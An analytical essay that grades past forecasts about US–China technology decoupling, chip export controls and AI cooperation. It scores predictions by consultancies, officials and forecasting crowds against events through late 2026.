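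The January 2024 forecast is the best of the series. Eurasia Group's *Red Herrings* (2024) again dismissed the danger of a US–China crisis, but this time it separated diplomacy from the technology dispute. The analysts expected the two governments to keep relations fairly stable while Washington widened its restrictions on Chinese chips and AI, and Beijing retaliated with export controls on critical minerals. Both governments did so before the end of the year, Washington with its rule on high-bandwidth memory and Beijing with its bans on gallium, germanium and antimony. The analysts named both sides' instruments correctly, although the American half of the forecast continued a trend, since Washington had issued a major round of controls in each of the two previous Octobers.

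For 2025 Bremmer and Kupchan forecast a "US–China breakdown", an unmanaged decoupling with technology policy at the front line. Events that spring fitted the forecast well, as Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 and China began to license rare earths. By December, however, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200. GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* called the forecast the least accurate prediction of the year. It said Chinese limits on critical minerals had convinced Trump that the danger to the United States was real, and both sides then took more care. As with ZTE in 2018, how accurate the forecast looks depends on when it is judged.

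Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) then reversed course, calling US–China conflict a red herring and forecasting at least a year of relative stability. They gave three reasons. Both governments had learned from the tariff war that fighting it would hurt them, through empty shelves in the United States and unemployment in China. Each needed time to repair a weakness, China in technology and the United States in critical minerals. And Trump cared more about deals than about rivalry with China. They expected Washington to pause important export controls, Beijing to free up minerals, and the two leaders to settle any flare-ups.

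That forecast has mostly held up to early December 2026. The truce is still in force, and Washington now reviews H200 sales case by case. In November, however, Washington issued a new control on remote access to chips. This does not fit a forecast of paused controls, although Bremmer and Kupchan had warned of flare-ups over technology. Their claim that conflict was a red herring was also narrower than it sounds, since they wrote in the same passage that strategic decoupling would continue.

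Washington issued large chip controls in 2022 and 2024, years for which the firm had forecast stable relations, and reopened sales in the year for which the firm had forecast a breakdown. A forecaster can be right about how well the two governments get along and wrong about what they do on chips, or the reverse.

### What an overall success rate is worth

Some forecasters publish a single success rate. The Financial Times got 15 of 19 questions right for 2017, and the winner of its readers' contest got 18. The newspaper counted four wrong answers of its own for 2019 and five for 2020 (Financial Times, *Forecasting the world in 2021*), five for 2024 (Financial Times, *Forecasting the world in 2025*), and seven for 2025 (Financial Times, 2025).

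These tallies are little help in judging US–China forecasting. The questions range from bitcoin to the World Cup, the answers are yes or no without probabilities, and the 2018 list had no question about technology exports. Memex's *20 Questions for 2020* predicted that China would become the world leader in 5G, but leadership could mean networks built, phones sold or patents held. The writers also predicted that Trump's average tariffs would not be higher at the end of 2026 than at the start, a forecast that can be judged at the end of this month. The winning reader's score of 18 doesn't prove skill either, because the best of many entrants will usually beat a small group of journalists.

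Yan Xuetong, who directs the Institute of International Relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported the most ambitious success rate. Yan's 2013 book *Inertia of History* forecast what China and the world would look like in 2023. Colleagues met in January 2024 to assess it, and The East is Read published Yan's own review in English as *Yan Xuetong*. Yan counted 298 predictions, two of which lacked data. Another, that China and the United States would have the most internet users, was half right because India had overtaken the United States. In total, Yan counted 243.5 of the 296 predictions with data as correct, or 82.3%.

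Yan was frank about the errors, and many of them concern decoupling:

- He overestimated China's growth, which he put down partly to national pride.
- He expected Japan, South Korea and the Philippines to seek closer ties as China grew stronger, and they became less cooperative.
- He did not foresee that several neighbours would stop relying on China for growth and the United States for security, and lean towards Washington for both.
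- He did not foresee that China would lose its place as America's largest trading partner.
- He underestimated populism, the turn against globalisation, and the power of individual leaders to change course, for which his examples include the American trade war with China.

Most of the errors he names fell in the second half of the decade, especially in 2022 and 2023. Whatever the overall percentage, the book would have badly misled anyone who relied on it to judge whether the two economies would separate.

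Yan also gives no status-quo benchmark for the 82.3%, meaning the share of the 296 predictions that a forecast of no change since 2013 would have got right. He treats anything above 65% as proof of a sound method and compares his result with weather forecasts, which he puts at about 90% accurate two days ahead. If a no-change forecast were 75% accurate, it would have got 222 predictions right, and Yan would be ahead by about 21. At 80% his lead would shrink to about seven, and at 85% he would trail by eight.

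The review does not report how a forecast of no change would have scored, but Yan gives some reasons to think the score would be high. He did best on the relative strength of the major powers, which he says changes slowly. He also concedes that predictions of likely trends add little even when they are right, citing his own forecast that China would pull further ahead of the other major powers. On internet users, a no-change forecast would have earned the same half mark as Yan's, since China and the United States already led in 2013. On Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, it would have been closer to the truth, because Yan expected relations to improve and they got worse. These examples do not prove that Yan did no better than a no-change forecast over all 296 predictions, but his 82.3% cannot count as evidence of foresight until somebody makes the comparison.

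### The case that interdependence would hold

Many people in business and academia thought the two economies were too entangled to separate. Some of them spoke at a conference in Guangzhou in November 2019, reported in Fortune's *Inside the Trade War's Tech Battle* (2019). Gan Jie, a professor of finance at Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, argued that the two countries needed each other and that the conflict rested on mutual misunderstanding. Deborah Lehr of the Paulson Institute, which works on US–China relations, said American business, at least, had recognised that decoupling could not happen, and that the United States could neither ignore China nor contain it. Paul Triolo, Eurasia Group's head of technology analysis, was pessimistic about the short term but optimistic about the long term. He objected to the growing view in Washington that every Chinese advance in AI was an American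 loss, arguing that AI was a small field whose researchers often worked together across borders.

There are serious reasons for this view. Decoupling costs both sides money, and the firms that lose sales have strong reason to lobby against it. Factories and suppliers take years to move. A government that cuts one link must also expect retaliation on another, so the dispute should stop well short of a complete break. Much of this prediction has held up. As of December 2026, the two countries still trade ordinary goods on a large scale, their researchers still collaborate, and Chinese chipmakers are still allowed to buy many foreign machines. In 2025, after each government saw how much the other could hurt it, they agreed to a truce.

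Many outcomes would nonetheless have fit the panel's forecast. Its members agreed that a *full* decoupling could not, or at least should not, be allowed to happen. This mixed a prediction with a wish and left room for a great deal of separation. Nobody gave a date or said which ties would survive. Six months later the US government cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories, and by then Triolo's own firm had published its forecast of a "great decoupling".

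Ben Harburg, an investor at MSA Capital, was the gloomiest of the four. He predicted that within ten years, by 2029, the world would split into American and Chinese technology spheres that could still work together, with China holding more of the power. He thought American export controls would hurt China at first but later hurt the United States by forcing China to become self-sufficient.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman drew a different conclusion from the same interdependence. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, published in *International Security* in 2019, they argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect where others already are. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and agencies able to use that authority. It can gather information from whatever passes through, which they called the panopticon effect,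 or shut rivals out, which they called the chokepoint effect. Their main cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. They also expected targeted states to seek protection or leverage of their own.

Chipmaking meets both of Farrell and Newman's conditions because factories depend on American machines and the Commerce Department runs a licensing system. The foreign direct product rule of May 2020 used that dependence to shut Huawei out, much as their theory would suggest. They deserve credit for identifying the mechanism but not for forecasting its timing, since they gave no dates.

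The two views differ mainly on whether the United States and China depend on each other equally. Gan and Lehr assumed that each side could hurt the other, so both would hold back. Farrell and Newman expected the side that controls the hub of a network to use that control against the other. Between 2020 and 2024, China's responses to US chip controls did not deter Washington from adding more. In 2025 China restricted rare earth exports, and Washington made concessions. Interdependence seems to restrain governments when both control a chokepoint and are willing to use it, which is also how Bremmer and Kupchan justified their forecast for 2026.

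### Grades

The table grades the forecasts against the record up to early December 2026.

| Forecast | Direction | Instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan in The East is Read: neighbours draw closer to China, 2013–2023 | Wrong | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| Financial Times: trade war in 2018 | Right | Right: tariffs | Right |
| Stratfor, in RANE: tariffs on China in 2018 | Right, but escalation missed | Right | Right |
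| Bremmer and Kupchan: protectionism in 2018 without tariffs | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Bremmer and Kupchan: technology cold war in 2018 | Right | Partly right: no chip controls | Right |
| Farrell and Newman, 2019: states exploit chokepoints | Right | Right | Cannot be judged |
| Gan and Lehr in Fortune, 2019: no full decoupling | Right so far for the whole economy, wrong for advanced chips | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
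| Harburg in Fortune, 2019: split technology spheres | Cannot be judged yet | Right: export controls | Due in 2029 |
| Bremmer and Kupchan: decoupling spreads in 2020 | Right for chips, wrong for goods trade | Right | Right for chips |
| Stratfor, in RANE: tighter controls on Huawei in 2020 | Right | Right | Right |
| Eurasia Group: closer integration in 2022 | Right for goods trade, wrong for chips | Cannot be judged | Wrong for chips |
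| Eurasia Group: stable relations, wider controls in 2024 | Right | Right on both sides | Right |
| Bremmer and Kupchan, in GZERO Media: breakdown in 2025 | Right in spring, wrong by December | Partly right | Wrong by December |
| Bremmer and Kupchan: truce holds in 2026 | Right so far | Partly right: one major new control | Right so far |

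## What officials predicted about cooperation

Heads of international bodies and senior officials also made predictions about US–China ties, but unlike the consultancies, they usually wanted to influence the outcome. A UN Secretary-General who describes a world splitting in two is trying to stop the split, and a Chinese president who calls separation impossible has export markets to protect. Anyone grading their statements first needs to separate forecasts, warnings and hopes. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a warning is a claim about what will happen unless somebody changes course. A hope is a claim about what governments ought to do, and it gets no score because no later event can show it wrong.

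### Reassurance from Beijing

Xi Jinping made the best-known Chinese forecast on 17 January 2017, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, three days before Trump took office. He compared the world economy to an ocean and argued that nobody could turn it back into separate lakes and streams by cutting the flows of capital, technology, goods and people. He gave no date, but a single lasting cut would disprove his claim. The October 2022 chip rules were such a cut, though Xi has been right so far about the two economies as a whole.

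Xi was less confident at home. On 28 May 2018, six weeks after Washington cut off ZTE, he told Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. That speech was a better guide to what Beijing was preparing for than the reassurances Chinese leaders gave at Davos. In January 2019 his vice president, Wang Qishan, again told the Davos audience that neither economy could do without the other. Four months later, Washington added Huawei to the Entity List.

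### Henry Paulson's forecasts

Henry Paulson was US Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis and later founded an institute that promotes US–China economic cooperation. Paulson (2018), in *The United States and China at a Crossroads*, a speech given in Singapore on 7 November, warned of an "Economic Iron Curtain". He said the two countries had spent forty years building links through goods, capital, technology and people, and that influential people on both sides now wanted policies that could break all four. Some Americans, he said, were calling for a Cold War-style system for denying China technology. He gave the speech six months before the US added Huawei to its Entity List.

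The speech contains several claims specific enough to check:

- **The hard line would outlast Trump.** Paulson attributed the new American view of China to both parties and expected it to shape this administration "and its successors". Biden kept Huawei on the Entity List and added the China-wide controls.
- **Asia would not follow a full break.** He doubted that any Asian country could afford to "divorce" China, or that America's closest allies were ready to. As an example he predicted that Asian governments would not abandon their regional trade negotiations with China to please Washington. India did drop out in 2019, for its own reasons, but the other 15 countries signed the deal in November 2020.
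- **Calls for separation would grow if China did not open its economy quickly.** China made no reforms on the scale he asked for, and the calls did grow.

Paulson's second claim holds for trade but fails for chipmaking equipment, where the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict some exports. He assumed allies could choose freely whether to cooperate. Like Bremmer and Kupchan, he did not foresee the reach of the foreign direct product rule.

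Of the four links, technology has weakened most. Goods trade reached a record in 2022, and Washington has restricted investment only in certain sectors. The number of Chinese students at American universities fell from about 370,000 in 2019–20 to about 277,000 in 2023–24, though the pandemic accounts for part of that. Paulson had said that some separation was inevitable and even necessary, but he worried that Washington was "flirting" with separation across the board. The outcome is closer to the limited separation he recommended than to the broad separation he feared.

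His best forecast came a few months later. In *The Risks of an “Economic Iron Curtain”*, a follow-up speech in 2019, he expected Washington and Beijing to reach a trade deal but tensions to persist, most intensely in technology trade and investment. The governments signed a deal in January 2020, and that May the Commerce Department extended its export controls to foreign-made chips for Huawei. He was right about both the deal and the continuing tensions, and he had specifically named technology.

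Paulson also predicted a "long winter" in relations followed by an uneven recovery. He gave no date for either, so the summits of 2026 might be part of that recovery or only a temporary improvement.

### Warnings of a world split in two

Guterres (2019) described the most complete version of the split in his *Address to the 74th Session of the UN General Assembly*. The UN Secretary-General recalled speaking of "winds of hope" a year earlier, but now he feared a "Great Fracture" in which the two largest economies would create competing worlds. Each would have its own dominant currency, trade and financial rules, internet, AI capacities and military strategy. He called the risk real but perhaps not yet large.

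Guterres listed the parts of his warning, so each can be checked separately. The dollar is still the dominant currency everywhere outside China, and both countries still belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). China's internet was already walled off in 2019, so that part described the present. The warning came closest on AI. Washington has tried to keep its best chips away from Chinese firms, and Beijing has drafted its own export controls on AI technology. Yet DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's chips, and Chinese companies were renting so much computing power abroad that Washington wrote a rule against it in November 2026. Neither government has achieved its aim of separate AI industries.

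Guterres's speeches don't show whether he got the timing right. He repeated the warning to the General Assembly in September 2023, when *UN secretary-general warns of ‘Great Fracture’ as world leaders begin debate* (Hu, 2023) described the fracture as still "looming". After four years, it might have been approaching slowly or not at all.

Two weeks after the 2019 address, Kristalina Georgieva gave her first speech as head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), published as *Decelerating Growth Calls for Accelerating Action* (2019). She warned that trade disputes could bring changes lasting a generation, including a "digital Berlin Wall" that would force countries to choose between technology systems. The warning was partly right. Some countries did have to choose. Under American pressure, Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never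 enforced, would have sorted most of the world into tiers by access to American chips. But many governments still buy from both sides.

Georgieva also estimated that the trade conflict could cost the world economy about $700 billion by 2020, or 0.8% of its output. That figure included the direct cost of tariffs and the indirect cost of lost confidence. It assumed that governments would impose the tariffs they had announced, but in December 2019 Washington dropped one planned round, and it later halved the rate on another. The pandemic then shrank the world economy by far more than 0.8%, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects, so the forecast is rated "cannot be judged". It also covered only tariffs, and Georgieva did not estimate the cost of the digital wall.

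In 2022 the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, publicized an estimate by the organization's economists that dividing the world into two trading blocs would lower global output by about 5% in the long run. The blocs have not formed, so the estimate's accuracy cannot be judged.

### Hopes for joint AI rules

People wrote a great deal about international rules for AI between 2017 and 2020, but little of it was forecasting. In the Asilomar principles, drawn up at a conference in California in January 2017, AI researchers urged developers to cooperate so that a race would not lead them to cut corners on safety. China's national AI plan of July 2017 set 2025 as the date for a first body of domestic AI law and called for work on international rules without setting a date.

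In 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a panel on digital cooperation, co-chaired by the American philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the Chinese founder of the online retailer Alibaba. Its June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, consists mainly of recommendations, including one that people should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. *AI Governance in 2019*, a yearbook that the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science published in 2020, contains short essays by 50 experts from China and abroad. Most of the essays review what had happened and propose what should come next, so they can't be scored as forecasts either.

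The yearbooks show what experts thought was achievable, and their optimism about general principles was justified. The G20 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a common set of AI principles in June 2019. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one AI resolution drafted by the United States and another drafted by China, and each country co-sponsored the other's. None of these texts is legally binding. An expert who predicted in 2018 that the two countries would agree on principles would have been right within about a year, but they still have no binding joint rules on AI.

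### What happened to scientific cooperation

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China science and technology agreement in January 1979, and for four decades the two governments renewed it about every five years. When it came up for renewal in August 2023, critics in Congress argued that it helped China acquire American know-how. The Biden administration extended it twice, by six months each time, then let it lapse on 27 August 2024. On 13 December the two governments signed a five-year renewal, backdated to August. The new version covers only basic research, excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI and advanced chips, and adds protections for researchers' safety and for data sharing.

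A forecaster who predicted in 2018 that the agreement would survive would have been right, but that prediction would have left out most of the change.

According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, American and Chinese researchers wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010, more than any other pair of countries. But the number rose by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth in that period. Across all fields, the number of joint papers fell in the early 2020s after decades of growth.

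Only some of the decline in cooperation was deliberate and so counts as decoupling. Some of it happened because the pandemic stopped travel. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage under which several academics were prosecuted. It probably also discouraged some collaborations that were allowed. Paulson had feared that the two countries' innovation systems might separate completely, but they have not.

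### What happened to talks on AI

The US and Chinese governments began discussing AI safety after the United States first imposed chip controls on all of China. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

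Biden and Xi made a more definite statement at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the statement in its written account of the meeting.

The next year brought the trade war and little cooperation on AI. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, specialists disagreed about what to expect. A Stanford University forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, focused on the uncertain promise of the new consultation channels. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the long-term prospects for AI cooperation "remain promising", but it gave no date for this forecast and no way to test it.

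In September, Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' negotiators had just held a first discussion of AI within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments put the agreement in writing, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported, though the Chinese statement was one page long. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using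 the channel.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some details before the next summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI systems and to set up direct alerts about serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a brief hug and upbeat talks, with the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The most important AI commitment emerged the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,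 2026). Later in the interview he described it as a commitment not to launch a *major* military operation without a human involved. The first version would cover an AI system choosing a single drone target, but the second might not.

It is unclear from the documents which version is right. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no mention of the military agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the Chinese account included a more general line that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding could cover much more than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons,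 but it is a much weaker commitment because either side can later deny the details.

### Whether officials foresaw both at once

The cooperative steps since 2023 have tended to fall very close to new restrictions.

| Cooperative step | Restriction nearby |
|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 1 November 2023 | Second round of US chip rules, published 25 October 2023 |
| Geneva talks, 14 May 2024 | Higher US tariffs on Chinese goods, including chips, announced the same day |
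| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 16 November 2024 | US controls on high-bandwidth memory, 5 December 2024 |
| Science agreement renewed, 13 December 2024 | The same controls, eight days earlier |
| AI dialogue announced, 26 September 2026 | Draft Chinese controls on AI exports, October 2026 |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | US rule on remote access to chips, in force the same day |

Governments issue so many measures that some of these pairs are coincidence. Still, the talks and the restriction did not stop each other in any of the six cases.

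Most of the officials did not expect decoupling and cooperation to happen together. Guterres and Georgieva assumed that more fracture meant less cooperation, as did Xi when he compared the global economy to an ocean at Davos. Paulson came closest to predicting the combination. He expected technology disputes to continue after a trade deal, noted that even hardliners in Washington were not against dialogue, and thought that separation in sensitive areas could go along with engagement elsewhere. He did not predict talks on AI, which he hardly mentioned in his 2018 speech.

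This mixture of restriction and cooperation was easier to foresee than it may look, because the Cold War had it too. Officials who invoked the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall left out the cooperation. Western governments jointly embargoed advanced technology for the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, but Washington and Moscow also set up a hotline in 1963 and signed an arms-control treaty and a science agreement in 1972. Rivals who are trying to hold each other back have extra reason to fear an accident or a misread signal.

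A less flattering explanation of the talks is that they required little of either government. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he promised that Washington would keep its chip restrictions in place. A dialogue that doesn't constrain either side's chips or models can coexist with almost any level of rivalry. On that view, officials who hoped for cooperation got meetings and very little else. Whether the two governments use the incident channel when something goes wrong will be a fair test of this explanation.

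| Statement | Kind | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, 2017: nobody can cut economies apart | Forecast | Wrong for advanced chips, right so far for the whole economy |
| Paulson, 2018: the hard line outlasts Trump | Forecast | Right |
| Paulson, 2018: allies and Asia will not "divorce" China | Forecast | Right for trade, wrong for chipmaking equipment |
| Paulson, 2018: an Economic Iron Curtain | Warning | Partly right: technology, some investment |
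| Paulson, 2019: technology tensions survive a trade deal | Forecast | Right |
| Guterres, 2019: a Great Fracture | Warning | Partly right for AI, wrong so far for currency and trade rules |
| Georgieva, 2019: a digital Berlin Wall | Warning | Partly right |
| Georgieva, 2019: $700 billion lost by 2020 | Forecast | Cannot be judged |
| WTO, 2022: 5% of output lost if two blocs form | Conditional forecast | Cannot be judged |
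| Fudan University, 2026: promising prospects for AI cooperation | Forecast | Cannot be judged |
| UN panel and Shanghai yearbooks, 2019–2021 | Hope | Not scored |

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

There is little evidence that the fracture Guterres and Georgieva warned of failed to arrive because governments listened and held back. The scoring rules allow for that defense, but whoever makes it has to show that somebody acted on the warning. Paulson asked China to open its economy and Trump to reconsider leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among Pacific countries. Neither happened. Because the conditions he set for avoiding the outcome were never met, his warning can be graded in the ordinary way, and it does fairly well. Georgieva asked for a lasting solution on trade, and a deal followed within four months, but the negotiators had been at work long before her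 speech and the deal did not last.

Guterres's warning is harder to assess because he asked governments to do "everything possible" to avert the Great Fracture, and almost any restraint would count as a response. The clearest case of restraint is the 2025 truce, which China's limits on rare earths explain better than a speech six years earlier. The warning therefore deserves little credit for the truce, and it is fair to say that most of the Great Fracture has not happened.

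## Whether governments would use export controls, and how far

Forecasts about particular export controls are easier to grade than forecasts about cooperation, because a rule has a date and a text. The earliest such forecasts about AI followed the Export Control Reform Act of August 2018.

### The 2018 law and AI software

The act told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security and to control their export. In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comment on 14 candidate fields, including AI. It listed 11 branches of AI, among them neural networks, computer vision, speech processing, AI chips and AI cloud services. Almost any commercial AI product would have fitted the list.

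Lawyers who advise exporters pointed to its breadth, and some AI researchers were alarmed. Jack Clark, then head of policy at OpenAI, said at the start of 2019 that export controls on AI would work well in very few cases, and that a mistake could do real damage to the field. The mood in Congress was more hopeful. According to the opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing on how officials were carrying out the law, proper controls would make "a productive relationship" with China possible.

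The rule that followed was very narrow. It covered only programs that trained a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data, and that met four technical conditions, such as having a graphical interface for marking examples of the object. From 6 January 2020, exporters needed a licence to send these programs anywhere except Canada. BIS put no general control on AI software for the next five years, so anyone who had forecast one overestimated the rule's scope.

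Clark's remark was a warning, and it may have helped to prevent what he feared. More than 200 people and organisations commented on the list, and BIS then wrote a far narrower rule. The evidence that Clark's warning worked is stronger than the evidence that Guterres's did. But software is hard to control because researchers publish their methods, so BIS might have written a similar rule without the comments.

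Most of the argument in 2018 and 2019 was about algorithms. Washington later focused on two other items on the same list, restricting AI chips in October 2022 and remote computing in November 2026. By January 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had the opposite complaint from Clark's. It wanted licensing officials to drop their "post-Cold War, free trade mentality" and refuse more applications.

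Trump's own statements were no better a guide to policy. In February 2020, amid reports that officials wanted to stop foreign factories from using American machines to make chips for Chinese customers, he tweeted that the United States would stay open for business and mocked the "always used National Security excuse". BIS published the rule on Huawei's chips three months later.

### Four scenarios for chips and equipment

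In December 2020, Saif Khan and Michael Page of CSET set out four possible futures that differed on whether China could still import foreign chips and whether it could still import the equipment to make its own.

| | China can import equipment | China cannot import equipment |
|---|---|---|
| **China can import chips** | China buys chips while building its own industry | China stays dependent on foreign chips |
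| **China cannot import chips** | China makes its own chips, many of them older types | China loses access to advanced chips |

Khan and Page gave no probabilities, but they described what would follow from each policy option. With no new controls, China's share of world chipmaking capacity would rise from 15% in 2020 to 24% in 2030, and Washington would slowly lose leverage. If Washington and its allies restricted only equipment, China's new factories would stall and the country would keep buying foreign chips, which Washington could still threaten to cut off. Restricting only chips would push Beijing to increase subsidies, which would benefit foreign equipment makers, while American chip designers would lose the revenue that funds their research. Restricting both would leave China struggling with "anything more than legacy chip technologies" and split the world's chip supply chains in two.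 It would also do lasting harm to American and allied firms and slow innovation everywhere.

For advanced chips, the double restriction came closest to what happened. Washington restricted both the chips and the equipment in October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments later restricted equipment too. But several of the predicted consequences did not occur. In 2023 Huawei launched a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, whose processor SMIC had apparently made on a 7-nanometre-class process, well beyond the 14- and 16-nanometre generation where the American controls begin. *All In*, an October 2023 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, pointed out that Taiwan's TSMC had made chips of that class in volume from 2018 without the newest lithography machines. SMIC's progress was therefore foreseeable in 2020. Supply chains have not split in two either, and the AI boom that began soon after the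 controls brought American chip designers record sales.

One problem is that the scenarios treat chips as one product. China lost access to the most advanced chips and the machines for making them, but it could still buy most of what it needed for older ones. For older chips, the scenario without new controls was more accurate.

Since January 2026 American policy has moved towards the scenario in which China may buy chips but not the best equipment. Trump's officials wanted this. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American AI technology, which is close to what Khan and Page meant by dependence. China has not stayed dependent in the way they described, because Beijing has limited the imports itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James,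 2026) reported in August that the first H200 chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

Khan and Page did not consider that Beijing might turn away chips that Washington was willing to sell, and none of the four scenarios covers this. They did consider Chinese policy, but their examples were subsidies and growth that would make China buy more.

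### Five chipmakers and a deadline

In the same month Foretell, CSET's forecasting platform, asked how many of five leading Chinese chipmakers would come under new American controls during 2021. The five were the memory makers CXMT and YMTC and the contract manufacturers Hua Hong, Hua Li and XMC. Foretell left out SMIC and Fujian Jinhua, which Washington had already restricted. A company counted if Washington added it to the Entity List, or if the press reported that the Commerce Department had told the industry to treat it as a military end user. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020) gives the final forecast of 88 people, who put a 64% chance on none, 21% on one and 15% on two or more.

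The correct answer was "None". On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, the crowd scored 0.20, while giving each answer equal probability would have scored 0.67. Forecasting closed on 1 April 2021, with nine months of the year left, so the forecasters were predicting well ahead, unlike in the SMIC forecast.

In December 2022 the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List, after a group of senators had lobbied for it, according to Electronics360's *Netherlands, Japan join US in China semiconductor trade restrictions*. If the deadline had been the end of 2022 and the crowd had given the same percentages, the right answer would have been "One" and the crowd's score would have been 1.06, much worse than guessing.

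In April 2021, forecasters saw a 36% chance of at least one listing in the next nine months. They would have given a different figure for a longer period, which can be roughly estimated by assuming the risk continued at the same rate. The chance by the end of 2022, 21 months ahead, would then have been 1 − 0.64^(21/9), or about 65%, and they should have expected roughly one listing in that time. As with SMIC, the same opinion about Washington can score well or very badly depending on the deadline.

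The choice of what to count mattered more than the deadline. The October 2022 equipment controls also applied to unlisted chipmakers, so someone who foresaw them in 2020 could not have expressed that by forecasting the number of listings.

### Expectations of Biden

People who suggested that Biden would go easier on China were mostly making accusations or giving advice, and they seldom gave dates. Trump said in August 2020 that if he lost the election China would "own the United States". In February 2021 Senator Ted Cruz held up Gina Raimondo's confirmation as Commerce Secretary over whether she would keep Huawei on the Entity List. That month Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he hoped for a more open American policy but thought the company's removal from the list extremely unlikely. American policy did not become more open, and Huawei stayed on the list.

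A milder expectation was that Biden would be as firm as Trump but more selective, and would act with allies, as he had promised in his campaign. Some specialists were urging a similar approach. In December, the Washington think tank CNAS (2020) argued that American controls were hurting American competitiveness, and that "opportunities for effective export controls are growing scarcer" because research spending and know-how had spread to more countries and China was a near-equal in many fields. This was fair as a general description, but advanced chips were an exception, because the few suppliers of chipmaking equipment were all in the United States or allied countries.

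The October 2022 rules showed that Biden had not softened export controls. He "dramatically expanded" them, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with the Cold War embargo. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written just after the announcement, called the package a "genuine landmark". The forecast of greater selectivity was more accurate, since the rules concentrated on a small range of technology, though within that range they covered all of China. The forecast about allies got the order wrong, because Washington acted alone and then spent months persuading others to join.

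### Whether the allies would follow

American officials admitted from the start that the October rules would become less effective if other countries kept selling. On 19 January 2023 INFER, the successor to Foretell, asked which governments would announce by 31 March that they were adopting at least some of the American measures.

Eight days later, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed to bar some shipments. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (Swanson, 2023) reported the deal from unnamed sources because the governments had not announced it. From then on, forecasters were mainly predicting whether the two governments would announce the agreement.

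*Will U.S. allies go along with new export controls on China?* (Frick 2023) reported on 6 March that Kevin Wolf, an export-control specialist at CSET, thought both countries would very probably adopt new controls, though they might instead quietly ask a few companies not to sell certain machines. Frick expected allies to hold back because they feared losing Chinese business and were not convinced that ordinary commercial chips were a security matter. Many also had no legal power to act alone, since their laws tied export controls to international agreements. South Korea was a harder case because its memory-chip makers buy the restricted machines.

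Wolf was right. The Dutch trade minister told parliament on 8 March, and the Japanese government announced licences for 23 kinds of equipment on 31 March, the last possible day. South Korea made no such announcement. The crowd's forecasts are odder:

| By 31 March 2023 | Crowd, 6 March | Crowd, at close | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan joins | 57% | 51% | Yes |
| Netherlands joins | 58% | 12% | Yes |
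| South Korea joins | 25% | 12% | No |
| Any other country joins | 16% | 8% | No |

The closing figures come from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of the following countries announce on or before 31 March* (2023). The crowd's forecast for the Netherlands fell sharply after the Dutch had announced their controls. The minister's letter named neither China nor ASML, so forecasters may have doubted that the staff would count it.

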